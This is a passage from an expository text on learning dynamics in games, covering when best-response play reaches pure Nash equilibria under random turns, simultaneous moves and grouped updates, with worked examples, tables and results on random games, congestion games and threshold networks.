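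*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes weakly acyclic games as the largest class in which a similar process, using better responses instead of best responses, is guaranteed to converge. This claim would be true if players moved one at a time, but players who move simultaneously can also leave a trap through a joint move. In the next game, each of the four players has two actions, so better and best responses coincide.

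| Player | Best response is 2 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 3 plays 2, and players 2 and 4 match | 1 |
| 2 | player 3 plays 2, and players 1 and 4 match | 1 |
| 3 | players 1 and 2 match | 1 |
| 4 | players 1, 2 and 3 all play 2 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is (2,2,2,2). From (1,1,1,1), only player 3 wants to move, leading to (1,1,2,1). Players 1 and 2 now both want to switch to action 2. If player 1 switches alone, player 2 no longer wants to. Player 3 then switches back, player 1 follows, and play returns to (1,1,1,1). The same happens if player 2 switches alone, so single moves never reach the equilibrium. But if players 1 and 2 switch together, play reaches (2,2,2,1), and player 4 can then switch to reach the equilibrium. With inertia this eventually happens, and play converges with probability 1 from all 16 profiles, although the game is not weakly acyclic.

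### Two actions, many players and ties

The usefulness of these guarantees depends on how many games are weakly acyclic. Amiet and colleagues studied two-action games with many players, where two independently drawn payoffs are equal with probability α. Each step of their random-turn process picks at random one of the switches that would strictly raise the mover's payoff. Their result covers values of α above 0 but below 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68. In this range, the probability that play reaches an equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

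Ties increase the number of equilibria because an indifferent player has no reason to switch actions. A game with n players has about (1 + α)ⁿ equilibria, where α is the probability of a tie. If each payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α is ½, and a 20-player game has about 3,300 equilibria.

Play may be unable to reach some of these equilibria. If all n players are indifferent at a profile, it is an equilibrium, but nobody gains by moving to it. On average there are (2α)ⁿ such profiles. As n grows, this number tends to 0 if α is below ½, stays at 1 if α is ½, and grows without limit if α is above ½. Amiet and colleagues prove that ½ is also the threshold for whether play can reach equilibria in general. When α is below ½, play from a given start can reach every equilibrium in nearly all large games. When α is above ½, the number of unreachable equilibria grows without limit, but play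 still reaches an equilibrium at least when α is below 0.68.

Their proof uses percolation theory, which studies what stays connected when each edge in a network survives with some probability. Moving along an edge of the cube of profiles strictly benefits the mover with probability β = (1 − α)/2. Exploring outwards from the starting profile requires checking each edge in only one direction, and with two actions these checks are independent. The set of profiles that play can reach therefore has the same distribution as the set still connected to the start when each edge survives with probability β.

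The 0.68 threshold comes from the minimum size of a trap. A trap must contain a cycle, and cycles on the cube have at least four profiles. When α is below 0.68, at most three profiles can be cut off in any one small region of a large cube, which is too few to form a trap. The theorem does not cover larger values of α.

### Nearly all many-player games are connected

Amiet and colleagues start from one fixed profile. Connectedness is much stronger, because it requires every profile that is not an equilibrium to lead to every equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues prove that nearly all many-player games with an equilibrium and no ties have this property. There are positive constants c and δ such that, if no player has more than

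δ√(n / log n)

actions, the share of connected games among those with an equilibrium is at least 1 − e^(−cn).

The proof is based on the number of satisfied players at each profile. If each of the n players has k actions, an average of n/k players are satisfied. Johnston and colleagues call a profile good if its number of satisfied players is close to this average. A good profile has many arrows leading in, from profiles where one of its satisfied players plays a different action, and many leading out, to profiles where one of its dissatisfied players has switched to a best response. Nearly all profiles are good, and with high probability every good profile can be reached from every other good profile.

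The proof must still deal with the unusual profiles. With high probability, every non-equilibrium profile can reach at least n/2 others, at least one of which leads to a good profile. In the other direction, if K is the largest number of actions, each profile can be reached either from at most slightly more than K log K profiles or from every non-equilibrium profile. An equilibrium has at least n neighbours leading into it, which exceeds this limit when the condition on the number of actions holds, so every non-equilibrium profile can reach it.

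The proof that games without best-response cycles are vanishingly rare is much simpler. If the actions of all but two players are fixed, the remaining two-player game contains a cycle with probability at least 1/8. Ten players with two actions each form five separate pairs, and each pair has 2⁸ = 256 such games, one for each combination of the others' actions. These 1,280 small games have no best responses in common, so the probability that none has a cycle is at most (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, less than 1 in 10⁷⁴. Yet in almost all ten-player games with an equilibrium, players can still get out of the cycles.

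The theorem is about large n, but Johnston and colleagues also sampled small games. They drew 10,000 games with an equilibrium for each of various combinations of small player and action counts. The share of connected games was close to 1 even for fairly small games.

Some exceptions remain with any number of players, because two players can cycle through four profiles, as in the matching pennies example above, while everyone else is already playing a best response. When each player has two actions, the average number of these cycles per game is about 0.012 with four players and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with ten.

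Weak acyclicity would be enough for random turns to succeed. Connectedness also means that someone who controls the order of turns can steer play from any non-equilibrium profile to whichever equilibrium they prefer. In a game that is only weakly acyclic, some equilibria may be unreachable.

### Many actions and the conjecture about random turns

Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that, with more than two players, random turns reach an equilibrium with high probability whenever one exists, as q tends to infinity. The conjecture covers games with many players and games with a few players who have many actions. In their simulations, random turns reached an equilibrium in almost all games that had one, even when the games were fairly small.

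The companion paper by Johnston and colleagues examines the second case, where the number of players n is fixed at three or more and the number of actions k grows for all players together. Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are not connected then tends to a small positive constant.

This constant comes from tracing paths backwards from an equilibrium. The equilibrium is the result of a best response in n environments, one for each player. In each environment, the player's other k − 1 actions give profiles that lead to the equilibrium. Each of these profiles also belongs to one environment for each of the n − 1 other players, and is the result of a best response in each with probability 1/k. Every environment therefore leads back to just under n − 1 further environments on average, and for large k their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution.

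This is a branching process, like a family tree in which each person has a random number of children. The line starting from one environment dies out with a probability η, which is the smallest positive solution of

η = e^((n − 1)(η − 1)).

If all n lines die out, which happens with probability p = ηⁿ, only a tiny share of profiles can reach the equilibrium. If at least one line survives, then with probability tending to 1, every non-equilibrium profile can reach it.

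Johnston and colleagues explain this second part through the long cycles in which two players alternate while the others stand still. For each combination of the others' actions, there is at least a 1 per cent chance of a cycle with √k or more profiles and a large set of profiles leading into it. If only two players could move, play would get stuck in these cycles. But when other players can move too, play can leave each cycle at many points and reach other cycles of the same kind, so together the cycles connect almost the whole game.

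For large k, the numbers of well-connected and cut-off equilibria are independent and follow Poisson distributions with means 1 − p and p. A game with an equilibrium is connected if none is cut off, so the share that are not connected tends to

(1 − e^(−p)) / (1 − e^(−1)).

This does not settle the conjecture, because random turns can succeed without connectedness. If a game has one equilibrium that is cut off and another that is not, every non-equilibrium profile still leads to the second, and random turns always succeed. They fail only when every equilibrium is cut off. The two Poisson distributions also give the share of games with an equilibrium for which this is true:

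(eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1).

| Players | η | p | Not connected | All equilibria cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0084 | 0.0132 | 0.0049 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.000013 | 0.000020 | 0.000007 |

Random turns fail from almost every start in the games counted in the last column. With three players, their success rate among games with an equilibrium therefore tends to about 99.5 per cent instead of 100 as the number of actions grows. This follows from Johnston and colleagues' theorem, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The conjecture, read literally, is false for any fixed number of players.

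The conjecture is nearly right in practice. The missing games make up about 0.3 per cent of all three-player games, which is less than the standard error of simulations with 10,000 games. As the number of players grows, the conjecture holds at least when all players have the same number of actions, because Johnston and colleagues prove that the share of connected games then tends to 1, whatever that number of actions is.

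### Why no simple rule works in every game

No rule of the same kind can remove the exceptions. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* studies uncoupled rules, under which no player's moves depend on the other players' payoffs. Johnston and colleagues call an uncoupled rule simple if players also respond only to the last profile and never change how they respond. Best response with inertia is simple, and so are rules under which players sometimes choose worse actions at random.

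The theorem, which Aaron Jaggard and others extended in 2014, shows that no simple rule can make play settle at a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. It applies to games without ties that have at least four players, or three players with at least three actions each. Games with three players and two actions each are an exception because, as shown above, every such game with an equilibrium is weakly acyclic, so play with inertia settles at an equilibrium with probability 1.

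The game with matching pennies between players 1 and 2 is enough to prove the theorem for four players with two actions. Suppose some simple rule succeeds in every game with an equilibrium. Start play at v, one of the trap's four profiles, and suppose player 1 is the dissatisfied player there. Now change player 1's payoffs so that player 1 always prefers the action in v while players 3 and 4 play 1. While they play 2, player 1 wants to differ from player 2, who still wants to copy player 1. The profile v is then the only equilibrium.

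In the changed game the rule must settle at v, so no player may leave v. Players 2, 3 and 4 have the same payoffs in both games and see the same profile, so they must stay at v in the original game too. Only player 1 can leave v in the original game, and player 1's only other action leads to the next profile of the trap. The same argument works with players 1 and 2 exchanged. Play therefore never leaves the trap, and the rule fails in the original game, which has two equilibria.

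This is compatible with the results on connectedness because the theorem requires success in every game. Inertia fails in some games, but Johnston and colleagues show that when there are many players, these are an exponentially small share of the games with an equilibrium. They point out that the same holds for several more complex rules already known to work in weakly acyclic games, including some in which players respond to regret or only to their own payoffs.

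Hart and Mas-Colell show that remembering the last two periods is enough to remove the obstacle. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if the last two profiles were identical and the action is a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Players then stay at an equilibrium once it has occurred twice in a row. At any other profile, somebody eventually changes action, after which everyone chooses at random and may play an equilibrium twice in a row. The rule always works, but it is little more than a blind search, and the number of profiles to search grows exponentially with the number of players.

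The positive results don't guarantee fast convergence either. Connectedness ensures that a path to equilibrium exists but doesn't limit how long players take to find it. Johnston and colleagues expect best response with inertia to take exponential time.

### Sequences between cyclic and random

Heinrich and colleagues also simulated partly random schedules, in which a sequence of p turns repeats forever. To make the sequence, they drew p − n players at random, added each of the n players once so that everyone appears at least once, and shuffled the result. If p equals n, the schedule is a fixed cyclic order, and as p grows it approaches random turns.

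In games with three players and two or three actions each, longer sequences reached an equilibrium more often. A longer sequence gives more chances for a player to move at a profile where their best response leads towards an equilibrium. In the worked game, the rotation 1-2-3 never reaches the equilibrium from (1,1,1), but the repeating sequence 1-2-1-3 reaches it at the third turn, because player 1 moves again right after player 2, and player 1's best response then leads to the equilibrium. If player 3 gets the extra turn instead, as in 1-2-3-3, play still never reaches the equilibrium.

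When longer sequences succeeded, they took more steps on average. Heinrich and colleagues see a possible trade-off between success and speed, and relate it to Durand and Gaujal's result that the cyclic order is fastest in random potential games. Some of the delay comes from repeated turns for players who are already satisfied. But the comparison includes only successful runs, which favours short sequences. A rotation that has not reached an equilibrium early is probably already in a cycle, so it is left out of the average, whereas a longer sequence can still succeed late and raise its average.

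### Congestion games with personal delays

In some well-known games, best responses can cycle, but random turns still always reach an equilibrium. One example is the player-specific congestion game, in which each player chooses one resource, such as a road, and the same number of users may delay some players more than others. Rosenthal's potential does not apply, because it requires everyone on a road to have the same delay. Igal Milchtaich showed in 1996 that best responses can cycle in these games, but that a short path of best responses leads from every profile to an equilibrium, so random turns eventually follow such a path.

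Ackermann and Röglin (2018), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, studied how long best response dynamics take to converge when each turn goes to a randomly chosen dissatisfied player. They began with games in which each player chooses between two resources, and drew each resource as a point and each player as a line joining that player's two resources. If the drawing is a tree, one set of delays shared by all players can reproduce everyone's preferences. The game then has a potential, and whatever the order of turns, play ends within 2n² switches, where n is the number of resources.

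The simplest drawing that allows cycles is a circle of n players and n resources. Best responses can cycle only if every player ranks the options, from best to worst, as the left resource alone, the right one alone, the right one shared, and the left one shared, or if every player has the mirror image of this ranking. With the first ranking, a player does best to go right if the neighbour on the left chooses the resource between them, and to go left otherwise. Everybody therefore wants to copy the neighbour on their left, and the two equilibria are "all left" and "all right".

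At any other profile, the circle consists of alternating blocks of players going left and players going right. Only the first player in each block, whose left neighbour has chosen differently, wants to switch. There are equally many blocks of each kind, so the next switch is equally likely to raise or lower the number of players going left. That number follows a random walk until it reaches 0 or n. If it starts at j, this takes j(n − j) switches on average, or 2,500 for 100 players split evenly.

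The process takes more draws if satisfied players can be drawn too. With two blocks of 50, only two of the 100 players want to move, so each switch takes 50 draws on average and the whole process takes 125,000.

In the same game, one fixed cyclic order can reach equilibrium far faster than random turns, while another may never reach it. Suppose 100 players are numbered so that each wants to copy the one before, and player 1 wants to copy player 100. In the order 1, 2, 3, …, 100, player 1 copies player 100, player 2 copies player 1, and so on, so everyone plays the same action after one round. In the reverse order, every player except player 1 copies a neighbour who has not yet moved in that round. The pattern of actions then travels around the circle forever, unless players 1 to 99 all start with the same action.

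Random turns are reasonably quick on the circle because the number of blocks cannot grow. Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in other player-specific congestion games the expected time grows faster than any polynomial. To support this, they attached small groups of players and resources to a circle so that new imbalances between resources can appear while old ones are still disappearing. They simulated games with up to 185 of these groups, or about 171,000 players, averaging over at least 100 runs for each size. The average number of switches appeared to grow faster than any polynomial, but they could not prove this. In a related model where players and resources both have preferences about their partners, Ackermann and others have proved that random best responses can take exponentially long on average.

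## All players moving at once

A potential guarantees that players reach an equilibrium when they take turns, but not when they all move at once. Each player's switch would improve the potential if no one else switched, but several switches made together can make it worse.

### Two identical roads

Suppose an even number n of drivers each choose between two identical roads, A and B, and the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. In equilibrium, half the drivers use each road. A road with k drivers contributes 1 + 2 + … + k to Rosenthal's potential, which falls when a single driver switches roads to cut their own delay.

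The table follows ten drivers who all move at once, six of whom start on A.

| Step | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 31 | 52 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

At the start, each driver on A has a delay of 6 and would have a delay of 5 on B. If only one of them switched, the potential would fall to 30 and the drivers would reach an equilibrium. But all six switch while the four on B stay, and the potential rises to 55. Road A is now empty, and a driver moving there alone would have a delay of 1, so all ten move to A, then back to B, and so on forever. The total delay stays at 100, the highest possible and twice its equilibrium value.

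The same thing happens from every uneven start. Everyone on the busier road switches to the quieter one, where everyone else stays, so after one step all the drivers are on the same road. Simultaneous play therefore reaches an equilibrium only if it starts at one. If each driver picks the first road by tossing a coin, the probability of an even split is about 25 per cent for ten drivers and 8 per cent for 100.

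### Why pairwise interactions allow only two-step cycles

The drivers cannot get into a cycle of more than two steps, because their delays come from interactions between pairs of drivers. A driver alone on a road has a delay of one unit, and any two drivers who share a road add one unit to each other's delay.

More generally, suppose each player i receives a payoff wᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) from each other player j, and the two members of a pair always receive the same amount, so that wᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) = wⱼᵢ(aⱼ, aᵢ). Player i's payoff is then

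uᵢ(a) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ).

A player's payoff may also include a term that depends only on their own action, for example because one road is longer. We can add this term to the payoff shared by one of the player's pairs. The other member of the pair then receives it too but cannot affect it, so nobody's best response changes.

If a(t) is the profile after step t, add up the pairwise payoffs between everybody's actions today and everybody else's actions yesterday:

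W(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢⱼ(aᵢ(t), aⱼ(t − 1)).

This is the sum of what the players would get if each used today's action against the others' actions from yesterday. Because the two members of a pair receive the same amount, it is also the sum of what they would get if each used yesterday's action against the others' actions from today:

W(t) = Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ(t − 1), a₋ᵢ(t)).

Tomorrow's total, W(t + 1), is the sum of what they would get by using tomorrow's actions against the others' actions from today. The change from one step to the next is therefore

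W(t + 1) − W(t) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(aᵢ(t + 1), a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(aᵢ(t − 1), a₋ᵢ(t))].

Player i chooses aᵢ(t + 1) as the best response to a₋ᵢ(t), so no term in the sum can be negative. If best responses are unique, a term is zero only if the player repeats their action from two steps earlier. The total therefore rises at every step unless all players do so. A finite game has finitely many possible totals, so the total must eventually stop rising. From then on, play either stays at an equilibrium or alternates between two profiles.

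For the ten drivers, the total includes −1 for each ordered pair in which the first driver's road today is the road the second driver took yesterday. The total is −36 after the first step and 0 from the second step onwards. Zero is its maximum, reached because each driver completely avoids yesterday's traffic, even though the delays are then as long as possible.

The total W also limits how long play can take to settle. If all pairwise payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, W lies between 0 and n(n − 1)M. Each increase is at least 1, so W can rise at most n(n − 1)M times. With two players, W is the sum of the potentials along the two alternating paths that make up simultaneous play.

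The theorem covers every congestion game with linear delays, even if players use several roads at once, because each driver adds a fixed amount to the delay of every other driver on the same road. It does not cover games with pairs in which only one player cares what the other does. In the circle game where everybody wants to copy the neighbour on their left, simultaneous play moves the pattern of actions one place around the circle at each step, so with 100 players the pattern can take 100 steps to repeat.

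### Threshold networks

Around 1980, Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved that a threshold network with symmetric weights ends in a fixed state or alternates between two states if all its units update together. Threshold networks are simple models of connected switches, neurons or people. Each unit i is in state 0 or 1. At each step it adds up the weights aᵢⱼ of its connections to units in state 1, and it takes state 1 if the sum is at least its threshold θᵢ. Symmetric weights mean that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. The proof appeared in French, and *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) contains a condensed English version.

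A threshold network is a game in which each unit has two actions, state 0 and state 1. State 0 gives unit i a payoff of 0, while state 1 gives it the sum of its weights to units in state 1, minus θᵢ. If the sum equals θᵢ, both states give the same payoff and the network's rule selects state 1. Adding a tiny bonus to the payoff for state 1 removes these ties without changing the choices, so the argument for unique best responses applies.

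The rising total W corresponds, with its sign reversed, to the energy function used in research on these networks. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) rules out longer cycles using the fact that this energy never increases under simultaneous updating. *An energy function and its application to the periodic behavior* (2013) compares it to the energy of a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, and applies a similar function to a model of how opinions spread. Researchers studying opinions used the theorem early. *On systems, periods and semipositive mappings* (Poljak and Turzík, 1984) cites a 1983 paper by Poljak and M. Sůra on societies with symmetric influences.

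The two-step limit on cycle length depends on all players moving at every step. In a symmetric conjunctive network, each unit takes state 1 only if all its neighbours are in state 1. *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism* (2021) shows that if different groups of units update in a pattern that repeats every three steps, such networks can have cycles whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the number of units.

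### When three players' actions interact jointly

The proof does not work if the effect of one player's action on another depends on what a third player does. This happens on a road where the delay is the square of the number of drivers, because each extra driver adds more delay when the road is busier.

The conclusion can fail as well. In the following game, all three players receive the same payoff, which is therefore a potential.

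| Profile | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | 0 |
| (1,2,1) | 1 |
| (1,1,2) | 2 |
| (1,1,1) | 3 |
| (2,1,1) | 4 |
| (2,2,1) | 5 |
| (2,1,2) | 6 |
| (1,2,2) | 7 |

At (1,1,1), only player 1 gains by switching, so play moves to (2,1,1). From there, player 2 could raise the payoff to 5 by switching alone, and player 3 could raise it to 6. Both switch, so play moves to (2,2,2) and the payoff falls to 0. Players 1, 2 and 3 could each now reach an equilibrium by switching alone, with payoffs of 7, 6 and 5 respectively. All three switch, and play returns to (1,1,1). This three-step cycle occurs even though the game has a potential.

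In the pairwise proof, W has the same value whether play goes from one profile to another or back again. With joint interactions, a step forward matches one new action with two old ones, while the reverse step matches one old action with two new ones, so the two sums involve different profiles. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, define a total for any potential Φ and any two profiles x and y:

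K(x, y) = Σᵢ Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − (n − 2)Φ(x).

In a pairwise game, K equals W. Auletta and colleagues prove that K(x, y) = K(y, x) for all profiles exactly when Φ is a sum of functions that each depend on only two players' actions. In the three-player game above, K is 7 + 6 + 5 − 0 = 18 for the step from (2,2,2) to (1,1,1) and 4 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 4 for the reverse step.

They use this condition to study a noisy version of simultaneous play, in which players follow the logit rule and sometimes choose worse actions by mistake. A process is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from state x to state y as often as from y to x. When one randomly chosen player moves at a time, noisy play is reversible in every game with an exact potential. When everyone moves at once, it is reversible only in games built from pairwise interactions. This fits the cycles that occur without noise, since a two-step cycle looks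 the same forwards and backwards but a three-step cycle has a direction.

Noisy simultaneous play can be out of equilibrium much of the time, even when it is reversible. Auletta and colleagues find that in a two-player coordination game where both ways of matching are equally good, all four profiles are equally likely in the long run, however rare mistakes are. The players therefore fail to match half the time, whereas they would nearly always match if they moved one at a time and rarely made mistakes. Each player chooses each action half the time under either schedule, so the schedules cannot be told apart from these frequencies alone.

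### Random potential games with three and four players

These examples show that simultaneous play can fail in potential games with three or more players. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated random potential games to see how often it does. In two-player games with many actions, simultaneous play almost always ends in a two-step cycle. But with three players and 50 actions each, it reached an equilibrium with high probability.

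The simulations used 1,000 games for each correlation between the players' payoffs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a finer grid above 0.85. The probability of reaching an equilibrium rose smoothly with the correlation and was close to 1 at high correlations, even when payoffs were not identical. Play also took fewer steps at higher correlations, and consistently fewer than 100 when the correlation was at least 0.9. The results were similar for three players with 100 actions and for four players with 50 actions, again with 1,000 games per setting.

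Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define a potential game as one in which each player's payoff equals the potential plus a constant. This is narrower than the usual definition, though they describe the two as equivalent. In an exact potential game, the amount added to the potential can depend on what the other players do. On the two roads, for example, a driver who switches changes other drivers' delays by different amounts, so the drivers' payoffs do not differ only by constants. The added amount doesn't affect a player's best responses, because the player cannot change it. But it does affect how well players do, so the payoff results below apply only to players with nearly the same interests.

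The same paper compares simultaneous best responses with softmax policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. In the policy gradient method, each player keeps a score for every action, chooses actions with higher scores more often, and gradually adjusts the scores to increase their expected payoff. In games with three players, 50 actions and correlations of at least 0.85, best responses converged about a thousand times faster than the gradient method, which often needed several thousand steps. The gradient method ended at equilibria with slightly higher payoffs, but players earned much less before reaching them. With 100 actions, best responses were between a thousand and ten thousand times faster.

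This speed requires each best responder to know what all the other players just did and which of 50 or 100 actions is the best reply. Some versions of the gradient method learn from the payoffs players have received, without a model of the game.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for three or more players, but they conjecture that the pattern continues with more than four. Heinrich and colleagues explain why simultaneous play is hard to analyse even when payoffs are independent. Suppose three players move from (1,1,1) to (2,1,1). Player 1 faces the same environment as before and must choose action 2 again, but players 2 and 3 face new environments, so their next actions are still random. If players instead take turns, the first repeated environment determines all later play. Two papers from 2026 do not answer the question, because Karelas and colleagues study two alternating players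 and Johnston and colleagues study paths on which one player moves at a time.

### Why a third player makes a difference

With two players, a two-step cycle alternates between two mismatched profiles, each of which combines actions from two equilibria. With three players, a cycle in which only players 1 and 2 switch also requires player 3's action to be a best response at both profiles. These profiles are not equilibria and don't have particularly high potential, so with 50 actions, player 3's current action is the best response at each of them only about one time in 50. Player 3 therefore usually moves, which breaks the cycle.

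A rough count suggests that play then reaches an equilibrium before it gets stuck in a longer cycle. Suppose each step takes three players to a profile drawn at random. With m actions each, there are m³ profiles, and by the birthday problem, play repeats one after about √(πm³/2) steps. In a random potential game, one profile in 3m − 2 is an equilibrium, compared with one in m³ if payoffs are independent. The next table includes the figures for four players.

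| Players and actions | Steps before a profile repeats | Profiles per equilibrium, random potential | Profiles per equilibrium, independent payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 10 actions | 40 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 3 players, 50 actions | 443 | 148 | 125,000 |
| 4 players, 50 actions | 3,133 | 197 | 6,250,000 |

With a random potential and 50 actions, play is likely to reach an equilibrium before it repeats a profile. The margin widens with the number of actions, m, because the time to a repeat grows like m^(3/2) while the time to find an equilibrium grows like m. With independent payoffs, play nearly always repeats a profile before reaching an equilibrium.

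This estimate is not a proof because successive profiles are not independent draws. In potential games, play probably reaches an equilibrium faster than the estimate implies. When only one player wants to switch, the switch raises the potential, as it does when players take turns, and the new profile has a good chance of being an equilibrium. This may be why simulated play took fewer than 100 steps.

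The estimate relies on the potential being random. In the two-road example, drivers on the same road face the same delays and make the same choice, so adding drivers does not break the cycle. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about congestion games and other potential games with similar structure.

### Why simultaneous play still does worst overall

In the 2021 simulations by Heinrich and colleagues, simultaneous play reached a pure equilibrium least often overall, random turns most often, and a fixed cyclic order fell in between. The simulations covered 418 combinations of players, actions and correlation, with 500 games for each, and every game ran for 5,000 steps. No game had more than 4,096 profiles, so simultaneous play had to repeat a profile within that time. Any simultaneous run that failed to reach an equilibrium was therefore stuck in a cycle, and more steps would not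 have helped.

This ranking is compatible with the high success rates that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found. When all players have identical payoffs, taking turns always leads to an equilibrium, so simultaneous play can at best equal it. When payoffs are independent, simultaneous play does much worse. For three players with ten actions each, it has about a 4 per cent chance of success by the rough count above (40 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance), compared with roughly 20 per cent for a fixed cyclic order. Simultaneous play therefore ranks last when averaged over all correlations, even if it nearly always succeeds at the highest ones.

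The two studies also sampled different games. Six of the eleven correlations that Heinrich and colleagues used were zero or negative, and more than a third of their combinations had only two players. Their three-player games had at most ten actions, compared with 50 or 100 in the later simulations. In games that small, play has less time to reach an equilibrium before it repeats a profile.

Heinrich and colleagues found that positive correlation tended to help simultaneous play, as it did the other schedules. The exception was two-player games with highly correlated payoffs, where two-step cycles are typical. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues later proved that these cycles are typical in large games with identical payoffs, and found the same in simulations where payoffs were highly correlated but not identical.

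### Large anonymous games

Earlier research on simultaneous play mostly dealt with particular kinds of games. Quint, Shubik and Yan (1995), in *Dumb Bugs and Bright Noncooperative Players*, studied two-player games between "bugs", which simply react to the opponent's last move. They argued that such behavior is sometimes more realistic than perfect rationality, and compared the bugs' results with those of players who choose equilibrium actions and players who guard against the worst case.

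Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011), in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, consider the other extreme, games with a very large number of players, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. Players do not see what others do and must learn from their own payoffs. During a stage of many rounds, each player keeps the same main action but occasionally tries others. All players then switch at the same time to whichever action gave them the highest average payoff.

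Kash and colleagues prove that if players explore rarely enough and stages are long enough, nearly all players learn an approximate best response in each stage. The population therefore closely follows simultaneous best response dynamics. If these dynamics converge from the given starting point even when players choose only approximately best actions, the population reaches an approximate equilibrium in a finite number of stages, however many players there are.

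The theorem assumes that simultaneous best responses converge, but does not show when they do. If everyone has the same payoff function and there is only one best response to each possible crowd, the whole population switches actions together. After at most as many steps as there are actions, it must repeat an action. If it repeats the action it has just used, it has reached an equilibrium. Otherwise it cycles, as in the two-road example.

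In one simulation by Kash and colleagues, players meet in random pairs and each contributes between 0 and 19 units of effort. A player who contributes x when the other contributes y gets 4xy − (x − 5)³. If contributions start evenly spread, the average is 9.5, and the best response to that is 9. The best response to 9 is 8, and the best response to 8 is also 8, so simultaneous play settles almost at once. Learners took about 10,000 rounds because they see only one other player's choice in each round. When payoffs depended on the average contribution instead, the learners' stages could be ten times shorter.

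Larger populations made learning more reliable. In the random-pairs game, two learners behaved chaotically, ten learned with frequent mistakes, and 100 quickly settled near the equilibrium. A single player's mistake or experiment has little effect on the average behaviour of a large group.

A small version of the two-road problem appeared in another simulation, in which 90 learners shared network links. In equilibrium, the players with the fewest restrictions should transmit at a rate of 9. But because other players were experimenting, a rate of 10 was slightly better as long as few players used it. Once a noticeable number switched to 10, a rate of 9 became better again, so a small share of these players kept switching between the two rates.

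Moving one player at a time can prevent such cycles, though having many players does not prevent them by itself. Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, studies games with n players and two actions, where each player has only a small influence on the others. The two-road game fits this description if delay depends on the share of drivers on each road. Babichenko gives a best response process that reaches an approximate equilibrium within a constant times n log n steps and then stays at approximate equilibria nearly all the time. Heinrich and colleagues list the paper among the studies of random turns.

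## Some players moving together

Simultaneous updating fails in the two-road game because each driver's best road depends on what the others do at the same step. This problem disappears when the players who move together do not affect one another's payoffs. Each of them would choose the same action whether or not the others had already moved, so moving together leads to the same profile as moving one at a time in any order. In a potential game, play therefore reaches an equilibrium, as it does when players take turns.

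### Groups of unconnected players

To see who can safely move together, we draw a network that links two players if either one's action affects the other's payoff. We then divide the players into groups with no links inside them, and the groups take turns. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, calls this conflict-free updating. If nobody has more than d links, d + 1 groups are enough. When we place the players one by one, each has neighbours in at most d groups, so at least one group is free.

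Suppose six players sit in a ring and each chooses action 1 or 2. Players 1 and 2 each get a payoff of 2 if their actions match, and so do players 3 and 4, and players 5 and 6. The other neighbours (2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 1) each get 1 if they match. The potential is the sum of the payoffs on the links, counting each link once, and is at most 9. A player's best response is always to copy the neighbour on the link worth 2.

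The table compares two schedules. In one, players 1, 3 and 5 move together, then 2, 4 and 6. In the other, players 1 and 2 move together, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. Both start at (1,2,1,2,1,2), where no neighbours match and the potential is therefore 0.

| Step | Odd players, then even players | Potential | Pairs of neighbours | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,2,2,2,2,2) | 9 | (2,1,1,2,1,2) | 2 |
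| 2 | (2,2,2,2,2,2) | 9 | (2,1,2,1,1,2) | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | (2,1,2,1,2,1) | 0 |

Players 1, 3 and 5 have no links with one another. If they had moved separately, each switch would have raised the potential by 3, and the result would have been the same. In the other schedule, the two members of each pair copy each other at the same step, so they swap actions and never match. After three more steps, play is back at the start. This schedule fails to converge although it moves fewer players at a time.

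### Revision rules that always succeed

Conflict-free updating requires somebody to know the network and assign the groups. Otherwise, chance may determine which players move together. Pierre Coucheney, Stéphane Durand, Bruno Gaujal and Corinne Touati studied this case in 2014. In their model, a revision rule randomly draws a set of players at each step, regardless of the current profile, and everyone in the set switches to a best response. Each player belongs to at least one set that the rule can draw. Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, explains their result that a rule reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every potential game with unique best responses if and only if the rule is separable.

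To check whether a rule is separable, we list the sets it can draw. We then repeatedly find a set with only one player left and cross that player out of every set. The rule is separable if this eventually crosses out everybody.

| Sets the rule can draw | Separable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Yes | Every player can move alone |
| {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} | Yes | Crossing out 1 leaves 2 alone, then 3 |
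| {1}, {2,3} | No | Crossing out 1 still leaves 2 and 3 together |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | No | No set has a single player |

Best response with inertia is separable because each player sometimes moves alone. The rule in the table's second row also works, even though players 2 and 3 never move alone.

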